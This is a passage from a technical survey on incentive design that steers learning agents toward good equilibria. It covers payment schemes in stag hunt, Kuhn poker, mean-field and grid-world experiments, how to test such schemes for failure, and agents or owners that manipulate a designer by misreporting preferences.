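Games with several stages are harder because the designer sees only the path that play took. It fixes a complete plan for every agent, picks one decision point, and measures how the agent's expected payoff from there on changes with its action. Two complications arise:

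- **Rare decisions.** Play may seldom reach the decision point. If it does so with probability ρ, the bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ρ².
- **Hidden deviations.** Other agents may depart from the plan in branches that play never reached. This could make an alternative look worse to the agent under study than it should. The designer therefore promises that agent its highest payment whenever someone else departs from the plan, provided that it follows its own part elsewhere.

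The designer has to repeat this for every joint plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Two-player Kuhn poker uses only three cards, but it has 4,096 joint plans and up to 98,304 combinations of plan, decision point and action to test.

### The Learn-Compute-Steer loop

Yorulmaz and Başar combine learning and steering in one run. Their target is the extensive-form correlated equilibrium that is best for the designer. In such an equilibrium, the designer draws a plan for everyone in advance and reveals each recommendation only when the agent reaches that decision, and no agent can expect to gain by disobeying at any point. The loop has three parts:

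1. **Learn.** About T^(3/4) of the T rounds go to payment tests. When the designer has a complete set of estimates, it halves the permitted error and starts again.
2. **Compute.** After every round, two no-regret algorithms on the designer's computer play against each other. One looks for recommendations that serve the designer, and the other looks for the most profitable way to disobey them.
3. **Steer.** In the remaining rounds, the designer draws recommendations from the average of those computed so far. It pays a bonus and compensation, as in Zhang, Farina and colleagues' scheme for a designer who sees only the moves.

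In a run of 100 million rounds with two agents, a million rounds go to learning. The bonus is 0.1 and the compensation is 160, on a scale where the highest payoff is 1.

With high probability, the directness gap and the designer's shortfall from the best equilibrium both shrink like T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. These are the same powers of T as in the scheme for known payoffs. The directness gap is a lenient measure of the learning rounds because it compares play with the plan under test instead of the final target. The shortfall, however, includes the value that the designer loses in those rounds.

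### The stag hunt and Kuhn poker experiments

In the stag hunt experiment, each agent earns 1 if both hunt and 0.6 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter earns 0 and the gatherer earns 0.7. Hunting is again the better choice when the other agent hunts with probability above 2/3. The agents learned with CFR+, and Yorulmaz and Başar averaged the results over 20 runs.

The agents began to follow the recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations themselves improved much more slowly. From ten different starting points, the agents first moved toward hunting half the time, because the early recommendations were close to random. They then moved together toward mutual hunting over about 60,000 rounds. Agents that started out hunting 90 percent of the time therefore hunted less at first, though they would probably have reached mutual hunting without steering.

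The designer's objective in this test was the agents' average payoff, so the designer knew from the start that mutual hunting was the best outcome. The experiment shows that the designer can move agents to a good equilibrium, but not that it can discover which equilibrium is good for them.

Averaged over ten runs of two-player Kuhn poker, the gap, the shortfall and the payments all fell over 50,000 steering rounds, after a rough start. The schedule includes only about 3,500 learning rounds by then, but the theorem's first payment test in this game would take more than 10 million. Unless the experiment used far shorter tests, the designer was steering before it had any estimates. The curves are therefore weak evidence of how long learning takes.

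### A fresh memory for every context

These results depend heavily on the assumption that an agent starts afresh under each new context label, which gives the designer something close to the resets that Huang and colleagues rule out. The method for one-shot games in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* needs only three signals per agent in the stag hunt, while Yorulmaz and Başar need a new context for every test.

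A software agent could meet the assumption by keeping a separate table for each label. A firm that sees the same market under a new label probably would not meet it, and its earlier experience would distort the tests just as it distorts ordinary binary search. Yorulmaz and Başar describe weakening the assumption as an important direction for future work.

### A designer who can only play

Some designers can't pay agents and can influence another agent only through their own moves. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved that such a designer can't always steer an opponent with unknown payoffs to the Stackelberg equilibrium if the designer knows only that the opponent's learning rule is no-regret.

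An inspection game shows how this can happen. An inspector earns 1 when a firm complies without an inspection, and nothing otherwise. One type of firm complies if the probability of inspection is at least 1/2, and a stubborn type complies only if it is at least 3/4. The inspector could earn 1/2 per round from the first type and 1/4 from the second, but doesn't know which one it faces.

Any strategy that earns 1/4 from the stubborn firm can let the probability fall below 3/4 only in a share of rounds that tends to zero. Imitating the stubborn firm hurts the other firm only in those rounds, so its average regret still tends to zero. The inspector sees the same behaviour from both firms and never earns more than 1/4. This argument requires that the firm can anticipate the inspector's strategy, and that the inspector knows no bound on the firm's regret and so can't tell how long to keep testing.

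Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that knowing more about the learning rule removes the obstacle for two kinds of opponent. The first always moves toward higher payoff, so the direction it moves shows which action is currently better for it. The second follows stochastic mirror ascent, a noisy variant of the mirror descent rules described earlier. If the player knows the regulariser and step sizes, it can work backward from each change in the opponent's strategy to the payoffs that caused it.

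### Agents that respond at equilibrium

Control theorists have made faster progress by assuming that agents don't learn gradually. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that choose a number, such as an amount of electricity, and immediately respond to each incentive with their best choice. The agents' costs don't depend on one another.

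One agent in their simulations has a private cost of x + x²/2 for action x, and the designer wants it to choose 0.5. With a subsidy of 1 per unit the agent chooses 0, and with 1.3 it chooses 0.3. If the designer knows that the cost is quadratic and sees these responses without noise, it can calculate that the required subsidy is 1.5. Binary search would work here too, because earlier subsidies don't affect the agent's later choices.

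With noisy observations, the designer alternates between random incentives, which improve its estimates, and the incentives that currently look best. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the total squared distance from the target over t rounds grows no faster than t^(2/3) log t. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* extends the approach to agents whose costs depend on one another's actions and who respond by playing a Nash equilibrium. It proves a rate of t^(1/2) log t for the squared difference in social cost. The theorem requires the agents' costs to guarantee a single equilibrium under every incentive.

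*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* adds a state that changes over time, such as the level of pollution in a shared river. The next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions, and the designer knows this function. Each agent has a private target for the state, and its private costs for effort and for missing the target are quadratic. At the start of each season, the designer announces taxes and subsidies, and the agents respond by committing to the equilibrium sequence of actions for the season.

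A designer that knew the agents' preferences could make the social optimum the only equilibrium, using taxes and subsidies that sum to zero. The paper proves that a designer that starts without this knowledge achieves this in the long run if the small random changes it makes to the incentives shrink over time, but not too fast. When they shrink at the best rate, the average excess social cost after H seasons falls roughly like H^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of variables in the state. Halving this excess takes about 8 times as many seasons with one variable and about 2,000 times as many with five.

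These results cover games with state, but the equilibrium assumption removes two of the main difficulties of steering. The agents' response depends only on the current incentives and state, so the designer never has to separate out the effects of earlier payments. Each set of incentives also has only one equilibrium, so the agents can't get stuck at a bad one.

With a single equilibrium, the intervention also usually has to be permanent, because the agents would return to their original equilibrium if the designer withdrew the taxes and subsidies. Stag hunters past the threshold, by contrast, keep hunting stag after the payments stop. For Markov games with several equilibria and unknown payoffs, a designer could write a short game as a tree and use Learn-Compute-Steer, but the number of joint plans would soon make this impractical. Yorulmaz and Başar leave a direct method for Markov games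 as an open problem.

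## Neural-network learners and large populations

Testing every joint plan is already impractical in small Markov games, and other parts of steering also become impractical as agents become more complex or more numerous. In the stag hunt, the designer plans its payments from two probabilities, but a neural-network policy has thousands of parameters, which the agents' owners may not reveal. Even if they did, the parameters would be hard to use because two networks with different parameters can behave identically. In a large population, the designer can't set a separate payment for each joint action, since 2,000 agents with two actions each have about 10⁶⁰² joint actions.

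Training a steering strategy also becomes slow, because the simulated agents have to play many games and adjust their networks at every step of every learning run.

### A stag hunt on a grid

Huang and colleagues tested whether a designer can steer neural-network agents when it can observe only their behavior. Two agents move on a 3-by-3 grid with a stag in the bottom-left corner and hares in the top-right corner. One agent starts in the top-left corner and the other in the bottom-right, so each is two moves from both the stag and the hares. At each step, both agents move up, down, left or right, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. A round ends when either agent reaches the stag or the hares, and both return to their starting corners.

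| How the round ends | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Both reach the stag together | 0.25 each |
| Both reach the hares together | 0.1 each |
| One reaches the hares without the other | 0.2 for that agent, 0 for the other |
| One reaches the stag alone | 0 for both |

An episode lasts 16 steps, enough for eight rounds. Agents that catch the stag every time earn 2 each, or 4 in total. If every round ends at the hares, they earn at most 1.6 in total.

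For agents that walk straight to their goal, each round is the matrix stag hunt with all payoffs divided by 20, so the stag is the better choice only if the partner heads for it with probability above 2/3. The stag is a worse choice for agents that are still learning to navigate. They seldom reach it in the same step, so they nearly always get nothing for heading to it, while an agent that reaches the hares alone gets 0.2.

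Each agent sees the grid as a small image of 3 × 3 × 4 values and chooses its moves with a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images. It learns by PPO with a learning rate of 0.005. The designer never sees these networks. At each steering step, the agents play 256 episodes, and the designer's own convolutional network takes all 4,096 resulting images as input. It returns eight payments, four for each agent:

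- for reaching the stag together with the other agent
- for reaching the hares together with the other agent
- for reaching the stag when the other agent does not
- for reaching the hares when the other agent does not

A separate payment to each agent for every pair of positions and every joint move would take 2,592 values.

Huang and colleagues also used PPO to train the designer's network, with total welfare as the goal and a β of 25. They averaged the results over five training runs. Without steering, the agents settled on the hares, but with the trained strategy they learned to hunt the stag together. Each training run took about 48 hours on one graphics card and a few processors, compared with less than five hours for the matrix stag hunt. In a simulated learning run of 500 steering steps, the designer's input alone requires 128,000 episodes.

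The experiment shows that a designer can steer agents without reading their policies, but the designer still knew the learning rule, because it trained on simulated agents of the same kind. The experiment compared the trained strategy only with no steering. A fixed offer of 0.21 to an agent that reaches the stag alone, like the earlier offers to lone hunters, would also make the stag the better choice in any single round. Without a test against such an offer, it is hard to say how much the trained strategy gained from watching the agents.

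### When recent moves are enough

A designer who sees only moves faces a partially observable problem, in which the best payment could depend on everything that has happened so far. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a short window of recent moves reveals the agents' current policies. In formal terms, the problem is m-decodable if some function φ satisfies

xₜ = φ(oₜ₋ₘ, uₜ₋ₘ, …, oₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, oₜ).

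Here xₜ is the hidden state, which includes the agents' policies; oₜ is the batch of moves at step t; and uₜ is the set of payments. The designer can then ignore anything older than m steps. In the grid world, the designer's network uses only the latest batch of moves.

Random policies never satisfy this condition exactly, because slightly different policies can produce the same moves, but an approximation may be enough. For example, if an agent heads straight for the stag in two thirds of rounds, the share observed over 256 episodes (2,048 rounds) will typically be within about 0.01 of the true share.

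More episodes don't show how the agents would act in situations that never arise, such as standing next to the hares when both agents always go straight to the stag. A PPO agent also keeps estimates of how good each situation is, which affect its next update but don't show in its moves. Two agents that play alike can therefore respond differently to the same payment. A longer window may help because it includes the agents' responses to earlier payments.

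If the learning rule is also unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest modelling it with another neural network, which takes random noise as an extra input so that its predictions can vary. The class of possible rules would then be too large for their maximum-likelihood probing to be efficient, so they propose using general exploration methods instead. One example is random network distillation, which rewards the designer for reaching unfamiliar situations. These methods scale better but are not guaranteed to identify the rule.

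### Treating a population as a distribution

When there are thousands of similar agents, the designer can track how many take each action without tracking them individually. This situation is modeled as a mean-field game, in which each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on the population's distribution over states and actions. A single agent barely affects that distribution.

Suppose agents in a large population meet at random in pairs to play the stag hunt, and a share x of them hunt. Hunting is again the better choice when x is above 2/3. The designer needs to track only x, regardless of the population's size. In a game with three states, three actions and ten steps, the distribution of agents over states and actions at every step takes 90 numbers.

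In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, Widmer, Huang and He develop a steering method for such games when the designer knows neither the transitions nor the payoffs. After each round, the designer sees the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent, with noisy readings of its rewards. The method rests on two main assumptions:

- **Crowding affects rewards but not movement.** The next state depends only on the agent's own state and action. The model can make a crowded road unpleasant, but it can't make the cars on it arrive later.
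- **Agents have low regret over every stretch of rounds.** Ordinary low regret over the whole run is not enough, because the designer changes its target during the run. As with binary search, agents that add up all past rewards can keep favouring the old action long after the change. Online gradient descent, with a small modification, meets the stronger condition.

### Steering without knowing the transitions

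If the designer doesn't know how agents move between states, it can't tell which distributions the population is able to reach. Widmer and colleagues therefore aim for a policy instead of a distribution. Let μ(s) be the share of the population in state s at a given step, μ(s, a) the share that is there and takes action a, and π the target policy. The excess use of an action is

g(s, a) = μ(s, a) − μ(s) · π(a | s).

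If the game itself pays nothing, the payment is

u(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · g(s, b) − g(s, a) + c,

where c is a constant just large enough to prevent negative payments. Overused actions earn less and underused ones earn more. An agent that follows the target policy expects exactly c in every state, so it has no reason to prefer one state over another. This is why the designer doesn't need the transitions.

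In a one-state game where the target is for everyone to hunt, the formula pays 2(1 − x) for hunting and nothing for gathering, where x is the fraction of the population that hunts. The payment for hunting is 1.4 when 30 percent of the population hunts and 0.2 when 90 percent does. Each round, the population as a whole could gain the sum of the squared excesses by switching to the target. Agents with low regret can't keep missing such gains, so the excesses have to shrink.

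### Exploring through the population

The designer can learn the transitions only by getting agents to try different actions. For each step, state and action, it estimates the probabilities of the agents' next state and keeps as a candidate every transition model close enough to those estimates. In the example with 90 combinations, a run of 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the total absolute error allowed in these probabilities is about 1.0 after 100 observations and 0.1 after 10,000.

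The designer picks one of these models and a policy that together give the highest predicted score, then steers the population toward that policy. If the prediction is accurate, the population is already doing well, and if it isn't, the agents' movements help rule out the model.

The designer changes its target only when some combination of step, state and action has been observed as many times since the last change as in all the rounds before it. This limits the number of phases to HSA · log₂ T for H steps, S states, A actions and T rounds, or about 1,200 in the example. This matters because agents may lag behind after every change. The changes can make the main part of the bound on the gap about 35 times as large as it is when steering toward a fixed policy.

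### Cancelling the game's own payoffs

If the game has payoffs of its own, the designer estimates them and adds payments that cancel them. The extra payment for each action is r_max − (r̂ − w), where r_max is the highest possible payoff, r̂ is the estimate and w is its uncertainty. The designer subtracts w to underestimate payoffs, so that errors in the estimates for the target policy, which the agents may not have tried yet, don't weaken the incentive to follow it.

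This can be expensive. Suppose the designer has learned the stag hunt's payoffs exactly and 30 percent of the population hunts. The designer then pays 4.9 for hunting and 2.4 for gathering, an average of 3.15 per agent. Paying 2.5 for hunting and nothing for gathering would give hunting the same advantage at an average cost of 0.75 per agent.

When everyone hunts, the designer pays the hunters nothing but still offers 1 for gathering, which cancels the game's own incentive to keep hunting. If the designer knew only that payoffs were at most 8, it would also pay every hunter 3 per round indefinitely. The theorem doesn't count these payments as excess cost because it measures cost against a baseline that cancels all payoffs. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist. For a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium like mutual hunting, the designer could rely on the game's own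 incentives and stop paying.

### How fast the gap and the cost shrink

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the goal function, K the number of phases, R(T) the bound on regret over any stretch of rounds, and D the error from estimating payoffs. With high probability, the total gap over T rounds is at most

L√(H³SAT(K · R(T) + D)) + 36LH³S√(AT · ln(THSA/δ)),

and the total excess cost per agent is at most

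4H√(T(K · R(T) + D)) + D.

For several common types of payoff function, D grows roughly like √T. If regret grows at that rate too, the average gap and the average excess cost shrink roughly like T^(−1/4), the same rate as for low-regret agents in one-shot games. If the designer also has to learn its own goal function, the rate slows to T^(−1/6).

The constants in the gap bound are large. In the example with three states, three actions, ten steps and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible gap for about the first 2.5 billion rounds. Widmer and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much faster the method would work in practice.

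### Searching for incentives in simulation

A designer can also choose the incentives before dealing with the real agents. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents until their behaviour settled, scored the result, and repeated the process with new incentives. The researchers chose each new set by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick the most promising next test. The designer has to know what the agents want, at least to a good approximation, and the game has to be a Markov potential game.

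One experiment used a section of London's road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 rounds of search, the method had found tolls on three roads that spread the traffic and clearly raised total welfare. In another experiment, the designer wanted 2,000 agents to spread over a map in a target pattern. In the one-shot version, the agents' distribution almost matched the target within 200 tests.

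The method assumes that the real agents will end up at the same equilibrium as the simulated ones. In a stag hunt, they may not if their starting policies differ from those of the simulated agents. The argument for convergence also relies on equilibria changing continuously with the incentives. But if the designer raises the offer to lone hunters from 1.99 to 2.01, mutual gathering stops being an equilibrium.

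Mguni and colleagues also describe incentives that affect which equilibrium the agents reach without changing the set of equilibria. Each payment is the discounted current value of some function minus its previous value. Over an infinite run, these differences add up to a constant that doesn't depend on the agents' policies. Some of the payments may have to be negative, and neither experiment used this version.

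Gradient methods avoid testing each set of incentives from scratch. With meta-gradients, the designer calculates how a small change in payments would alter the agents' next update, and how that would affect later updates and the designer's own score. For example, if a stag hunter has a hunting probability of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.01, raising the payment for hunting by 1 increases that probability by about 0.002 at the next update. Yang and colleagues applied meta-gradients to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2022. Meta-gradients can account for the learning process, but they require a differentiable model of the learning rule. Other gradient methods differentiate the equilibrium directly, and usually assume that there is only one.

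### Networks that predict equilibria

*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) replaces the simulated learning run with a neural network that predicts a game's equilibrium from its payoffs. The designer trains a second network to propose incentives by following gradients back through the first. After training, the second network can propose incentives for a new game without another search. The paper uses one equilibrium-predicting network for each type of equilibrium, and each covers two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player.

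Since a game can have many equilibria, the first network predicts the approximate correlated equilibrium with the most entropy, the one closest to uniformly random play. In the stag hunt, under the exact maximum-entropy equilibrium, both agents hunt in 37 percent of rounds, both gather in 26 percent, and they mismatch in the remaining 37 percent. Independent learners that follow natural policy gradient almost always end up at one of the two pure equilibria. The prediction also doesn't depend on where the agents start, so it can't show whether a temporary payment would be enough.

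Thoma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and checked the results with an exact equilibrium solver. They used both correlated equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it.

| Task and measure | Correlated: network | Correlated: exact | Coarse: network | Coarse: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: rise in the designer's payoff | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
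| Scheduling: fall in the time until all jobs finish | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Matching a target outcome: distance left (0.40 for uniform play) | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The incentives helped on average, but much less than the network had predicted. In the contract task with correlated equilibria, they left the designer worse off in 48 percent of games. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the second network learned to exploit errors in the first, and suggest continuing to train the first on the games the second produces.

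### Agents that don't affect one another

The problem becomes easier if the agents' choices affect the designer but not each other. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026), each agent solves its own Markov decision process and chooses a best policy for the given payments, breaking ties in the designer's favor. The designer adjusts the payments and the predicted policies together, while requiring each predicted policy to earn its agent as much as a best response would.

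This method provably approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but that point may be far from the best solution. In one of the paper's examples, the designer earns 5 for persuading one agent and 6 for persuading both. Persuading the first agent costs 1 and the second costs 2. The best plan is to pay only the first, for a net gain of 4, but paying nobody is also a stationary point.

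Wei and colleagues found the same problem in a 6-by-6 grid world, where the designer wanted two robots to go to less attractive goals. All three runs started with payments of 2 and differed only in the predicted policies they started from. The designer's final score was 8.94 when the run started from the policies the designer wanted, 0.07 when it started from the robots' best responses, and 1.75 when it started from a mixture of good and bad policies. A designer can try several starting points on a computer and keep the best result. The method can't handle a stag hunt, because each hunter's best choice depends on what the other does.

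| Method | How agents respond | When the designer sets the payments | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, grid world | By a learning rule the designer can simulate | During learning | 2 neural-network agents |
| Widmer and colleagues | With low regret over every stretch of rounds | During learning | None |
| Mguni and colleagues | By reaching the same equilibrium as simulated learners | Beforehand | 2,000 agents |
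| Thoma and colleagues | With the most random approximate correlated equilibrium | Beforehand | 2 agents with 16 actions each |
| Wei and colleagues | With individual best policies, and ties in the designer's favour | Beforehand | 2 robots |

Setting the payments beforehand can work well if they leave the agents with only one equilibrium, as an offer of 3 to lone hunters does. If several equilibria remain, the result depends on how the agents learn and where they start, and fixed payments can't be adjusted if the agents begin moving toward the wrong one.

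## Testing a steering scheme and recognising its failures

A steering scheme that works in its designer's simulations can fail with real agents, which may start from different policies or learn differently. The designer gets only one run with the real agents and so has to look for these failures in simulation first.

### A test on simulated agents

In two-player matrix games, Huang and colleagues average their results over an evenly spaced grid of 25 starting policies, from 0.1 to 0.9 for each agent. A fuller test would have five steps:

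1. Run the finished scheme from every point on the grid, and from policies close to the equilibrium that the agents are supposed to leave.
2. Repeat this with learning rules that the designer left out of training, including slower and faster learners and at least one rule of a different kind.
3. Record the mean and the worst steering gap, the total payment and each agent's own return.
4. Compare the results with three baselines: no payment, a constant bonus, and a designer who knows the learning rule.
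5. Stop the payments and let the agents keep learning.

Huang and colleagues cover part of this list in their experiments. They compared their explore-then-exploit method with a designer who knew the agents' learning rule, but in every test with an unknown rule, the true rule was on the designer's list of candidate rules. They report the agents' policies at the end of steering, but not what the agents did afterwards.

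As an example, the table shows the results of the standing offer of 3 to lone hunters after 500 steps from the 25 starting points, with total welfare as the goal. The last column counts the starting points from which the agents return to gathering once the offer ends.

| Learners | Mean gap | Worst gap | Mean cost | Worst cost | Failures after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient, rate 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 386 | 658 | 0 |
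| Natural policy gradient, rate 0.005 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 603 | 1,017 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent, rate 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 139 | 241 | 0 |

Without payments, the first group would end up gathering from 19 of the 25 points, so the offer clearly helps. A trained strategy should do better than this offer to justify training it.

The one failure occurs when two slow learners both start at 0.1 and reach only 0.58 by step 500, below the threshold of 2/3. A reader given only the mean gap of 1.6 would miss this. The designer pays the most when one agent starts at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, because it keeps paying the willing hunter while its partner learns.

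The grid also misses a failure in the first group. Even these faster learners are still short of the threshold at step 500 if both start below about 0.013. The grid has no points below that value, but agents that have been gathering for a long time may well start that low.

If the agents' updates are random, each starting point needs many runs. Even if 125 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 2.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

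### Withdrawing the payments

The stag hunt passes the withdrawal test once both agents hunt with probability above 2/3, because every update without payments then makes them hunt more often. The designer can measure how secure this result is by disturbing it, for example by replacing one agent with a newcomer after the payments stop. On the dividing curve that Panageas and Piliouras found, if the remaining agent hunts with probability 0.7, both end up hunting only if the newcomer starts above 0.63. That threshold falls to 0.35 if the remaining agent is at 0.9, and to 0.10 if it is at 0.99. Continuing the payments a little longer than necessary therefore makes the result much more secure.

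Steering quickly fails the test in the one-round prisoner's dilemma. If the designer pays two agents with a learning rate of 0.01 until they cooperate 99 percent of the time, their cooperation rate falls to 50 percent about 250 updates after the payments stop.

The failure is slower in matching pennies. Let u and v be the two players' log-odds of choosing heads, which are both zero at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, one unpaid update changes u by αv and v by −αu, where α is the learning rate. The agents therefore spiral away from the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) per update, which explains the tenfold growth at a learning rate of 10.

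At a learning rate of 0.01, a full circle takes about 628 updates, and the agents' distance from the equilibrium grows by only 2.5 percent in 500 updates. The agents never return to the equilibrium on their own, so the steering scheme has to keep correcting them to hold them there. A short test would show little more than a slight drift, and averages would hide the problem too, because each player still chooses heads about half the time over a full circle. The designer should therefore look at the policies themselves, run the test for longer than the steering phase, and deliberately disturb the agents.

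### When the true rule is not on the list

The bound that Huang and colleagues use for infinite classes also covers the case where the true learning rule is not among the candidates. Let ε₀ now be the largest total variation distance between the next policies under the true rule and under the closest candidate. The expected final scores under the two rules then differ by at most T · ε₀ times the maximum score, and the expected total costs by at most T² · ε₀ times the highest possible cost of one step.

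With an ε₀ of 0.0001 and 500 steps, the score can be off by up to 0.05 times its maximum and the cost by up to 25 times the highest cost of a single step. We can pair a run under the true rule with a run under the candidate so that they separate with probability at most 0.0001 at each step. After 500 steps they are still identical with probability at least 0.95, and otherwise the score is off by at most its full range, which gives the figure of 0.05. For the cost, we add the possible errors from all 500 steps. Since the runs have had little time to separate in the early steps, this argument gives about 12.5 times the highest step cost, half the published bound.

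In the stag hunt with a cap of 10, the designer can spend at most 20 per step, so the published bound allows a cost error of 500. Huang and colleagues report costs of around 10 for their two-candidate experiment. The bound on the score allows an error of 0.3 in total welfare, which is 30 times the gap they count as success.

Few missing rules are even this close to a candidate. If an agent's learning rate has a standard deviation of 0.3, an ε₀ of 0.0001 requires the true mean to be within about 0.00008 of the candidate's. With a true mean of 0.71 and a candidate mean of 0.70, the bound no longer rules anything out, though the mistake would hardly matter in practice. Simulating rules that the designer left out of training is a more informative check.

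A candidate list that omits the true learning rule can also make the designer overconfident. Suppose the candidates have mean learning rates of 0.7 and 1.0, but the true mean is 0.4. Each observed rate then multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by about 4.5 on average, compared with 1.65 if 0.7 were correct, so the designer becomes certain of 0.7 faster than if it were the true mean.

A designer can detect this failure from the prediction errors, but not from the belief. After 20 steps, the average observed rate would be around 0.4, more than four standard errors below what the favoured candidate predicts. A designer who sees this should stop trusting the list and switch to a scheme that doesn't need one, such as the standing offer.

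### Memory, noise and low caps

Agents with a long memory can respond differently to the same payment even when their current policies are the same. The designer may notice this as prediction errors that keep the same sign for many steps in a row. Adding a short memory to the designer's state solves the problem, but the state grows quickly. For two stag hunters with a separate payment for each action, a memory of ten steps raises the number of inputs from 2 to 56. The withdrawal test also has to run for longer than the agents' memory, because an agent that responds to its average reward over the last 100 steps will still be influenced by payments for a while after they stop.

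Noisy observations can make the designer stop too early. Suppose it follows the steady plan from the earlier example, watches 100 moves by each agent after every update, and withdraws the payments the first time both appear to hunt at least 70 percent of the time. Because every update brings another chance of a misleading sample, it has about a 60 percent chance of stopping while both agents' true hunting rates are still below the 2/3 threshold. The agents then drift back to gathering. Waiting for several such readings in a row, or for a higher figure such as 80 percent, makes stopping too early much less likely.

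When a payment cap is too low, the payments stay at the cap while the agents' behaviour barely changes or shifts away from the target. If both stag hunters start at 0.3 and the designer can pay at most 1 per hunt, gathering remains the better action and they hunt less and less. With a cap of 1.2 they reach the threshold in about 360 steps, and with a cap of 2 in about 110. A small increase in the cap can determine whether steering works by the deadline.

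### Agents that exploit the designer

Some agents may change their behaviour because someone is paying them to learn. The "avaricious" agents in the ten-agent experiment slow down when the pay is good, but they follow a fixed formula. A strategic agent, or its owner, can choose whatever behaviour earns the most money.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a no-regret learning agent what they want and then let it play for them. A user can gain by misstating what they want, even though the agent works only for them, because the other agents adapt to what it does.

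In one example, two firms each choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both firms report their costs honestly to their agents, each produces 1/6 and earns 1/36 per round. If the first firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8, the agent produces 1/4 and the other firm's agent cuts back to 1/8. This raises the first firm's profit to 1/32 and lowers its rival's to 1/64. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns only 1/50. In a two-by-two game from the same paper, however, both users end up better off when both misreport.

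The same trick works against a steering designer. Suppose a stag hunter's owner tells it that mutual gathering is worth 3 instead of 2. A designer who infers payoffs from behaviour will offer this agent 3.1 for hunting alone, instead of the 2.1 it would offer an honest agent. If the partner hunts with probability y, the agent sees an advantage of 0.1 + 0.9y for hunting with or without the lie, so it learns at the same speed. The owner collects 48 percent more for every lone hunt, and the designer has to pay for longer because the agent's threshold is now 3/4. The designer can't detect the lie from behaviour alone, since an agent that really valued mutual gathering at 3 would act in the same way.

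Pretending can be costly while the designer is still learning. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a regulator infers each traveller's type from past choices and offers larger subsidies to those who need more persuasion. A keen cyclist could imitate a driver to get a larger subsidy, but would then have to keep driving. Araldo and colleagues prove that imitation doesn't pay in any round t with

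t < 1 + (2 / I) · (C / R)².

Here C is the smallest utility loss from imitation per round, R is the difference in expected utility between the highest and the lowest subsidy, and I measures how much one round's choice reveals about the type. If C is half of R and I is 0.01, the guarantee covers the first 50 rounds. It covers fewer rounds when the types are easier to tell apart. A probing strategy trained to identify types quickly can therefore also make it easier to profit from imitation.

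In simulations based on travel choices in London, honest travellers did better than imitators, but imitators did better when the regulator believed whatever travellers reported. However, the largest subsidy was only £0.90, so there was little to gain from cheating. The model also assumes that a cheat picks one false type and keeps to it, whereas a cleverer cheat might switch back once the regulator had reached a conclusion.

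Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, allow for more flexible manipulation. A leader estimates a follower's private type from noisy observations of its actions, and the follower distorts those actions to mislead her. Let C be the follower's budget, which limits the expected sum of its squared distortions over T rounds, up to a constant factor. The leader's worst-case regret grows like log T if C is small and like C otherwise, but never faster than linearly in T. A follower whose budget allows a constant amount of distortion per round can therefore keep the leader's average regret from going to zero. The leader can achieve the best possible rate with a simple running average of the observations, without knowing C.

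Güçlü and colleagues also found a case where a little manipulation helped the leader. Her estimates were biased toward zero, and the follower wanted them at three times the true value, so it pushed them toward the true value. But her average regret fell by only about 0.3 percent, and a larger budget raised it by about 6 percent.

The designer can make manipulation less attractive by responding slowly. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, consider a single agent that reports a private type in every round and may lie to gain later. They delay the principal's use of the reports, so an agent that discounts the future behaves almost as if it cared only about the present. The principal's regret over T rounds then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

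A more patient agent requires a longer delay. If the agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per round, everything it could gain after a delay of 50 rounds is worth at most 5 percent of one round's largest gain. With a factor of 0.99, that bound is still 66 percent after a delay of 500 rounds, which is too long for a designer who has only 500 steps in total.

A changing population causes a related problem. Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, study a principal that meets agents of different types in an order chosen by an adversary. The principal's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if it has no prior knowledge of how agents behave, but only with the square root of that number if it knows how each type responds to every incentive. Designers who expect newcomers should therefore include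 them in their tests.

### Goals that harm the agents

A scheme can also maximise its goal function and still produce a bad result. Suppose the designer wants the agents in a stag hunt to coordinate, and scores the scheme by the probability that both choose the same action. Agents that start at 0.6 will drift to mutual gathering without any payment. The score is then perfect, but total welfare is 4 instead of 10.

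The designer's interests may also conflict with the agents'. When the designer pursues its own objective, as in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* and the work of Yorulmaz and Başar, it considers the agents' payoffs only to ensure that no agent gains by disobeying. An equilibrium that is bad for the agents also satisfies that condition.

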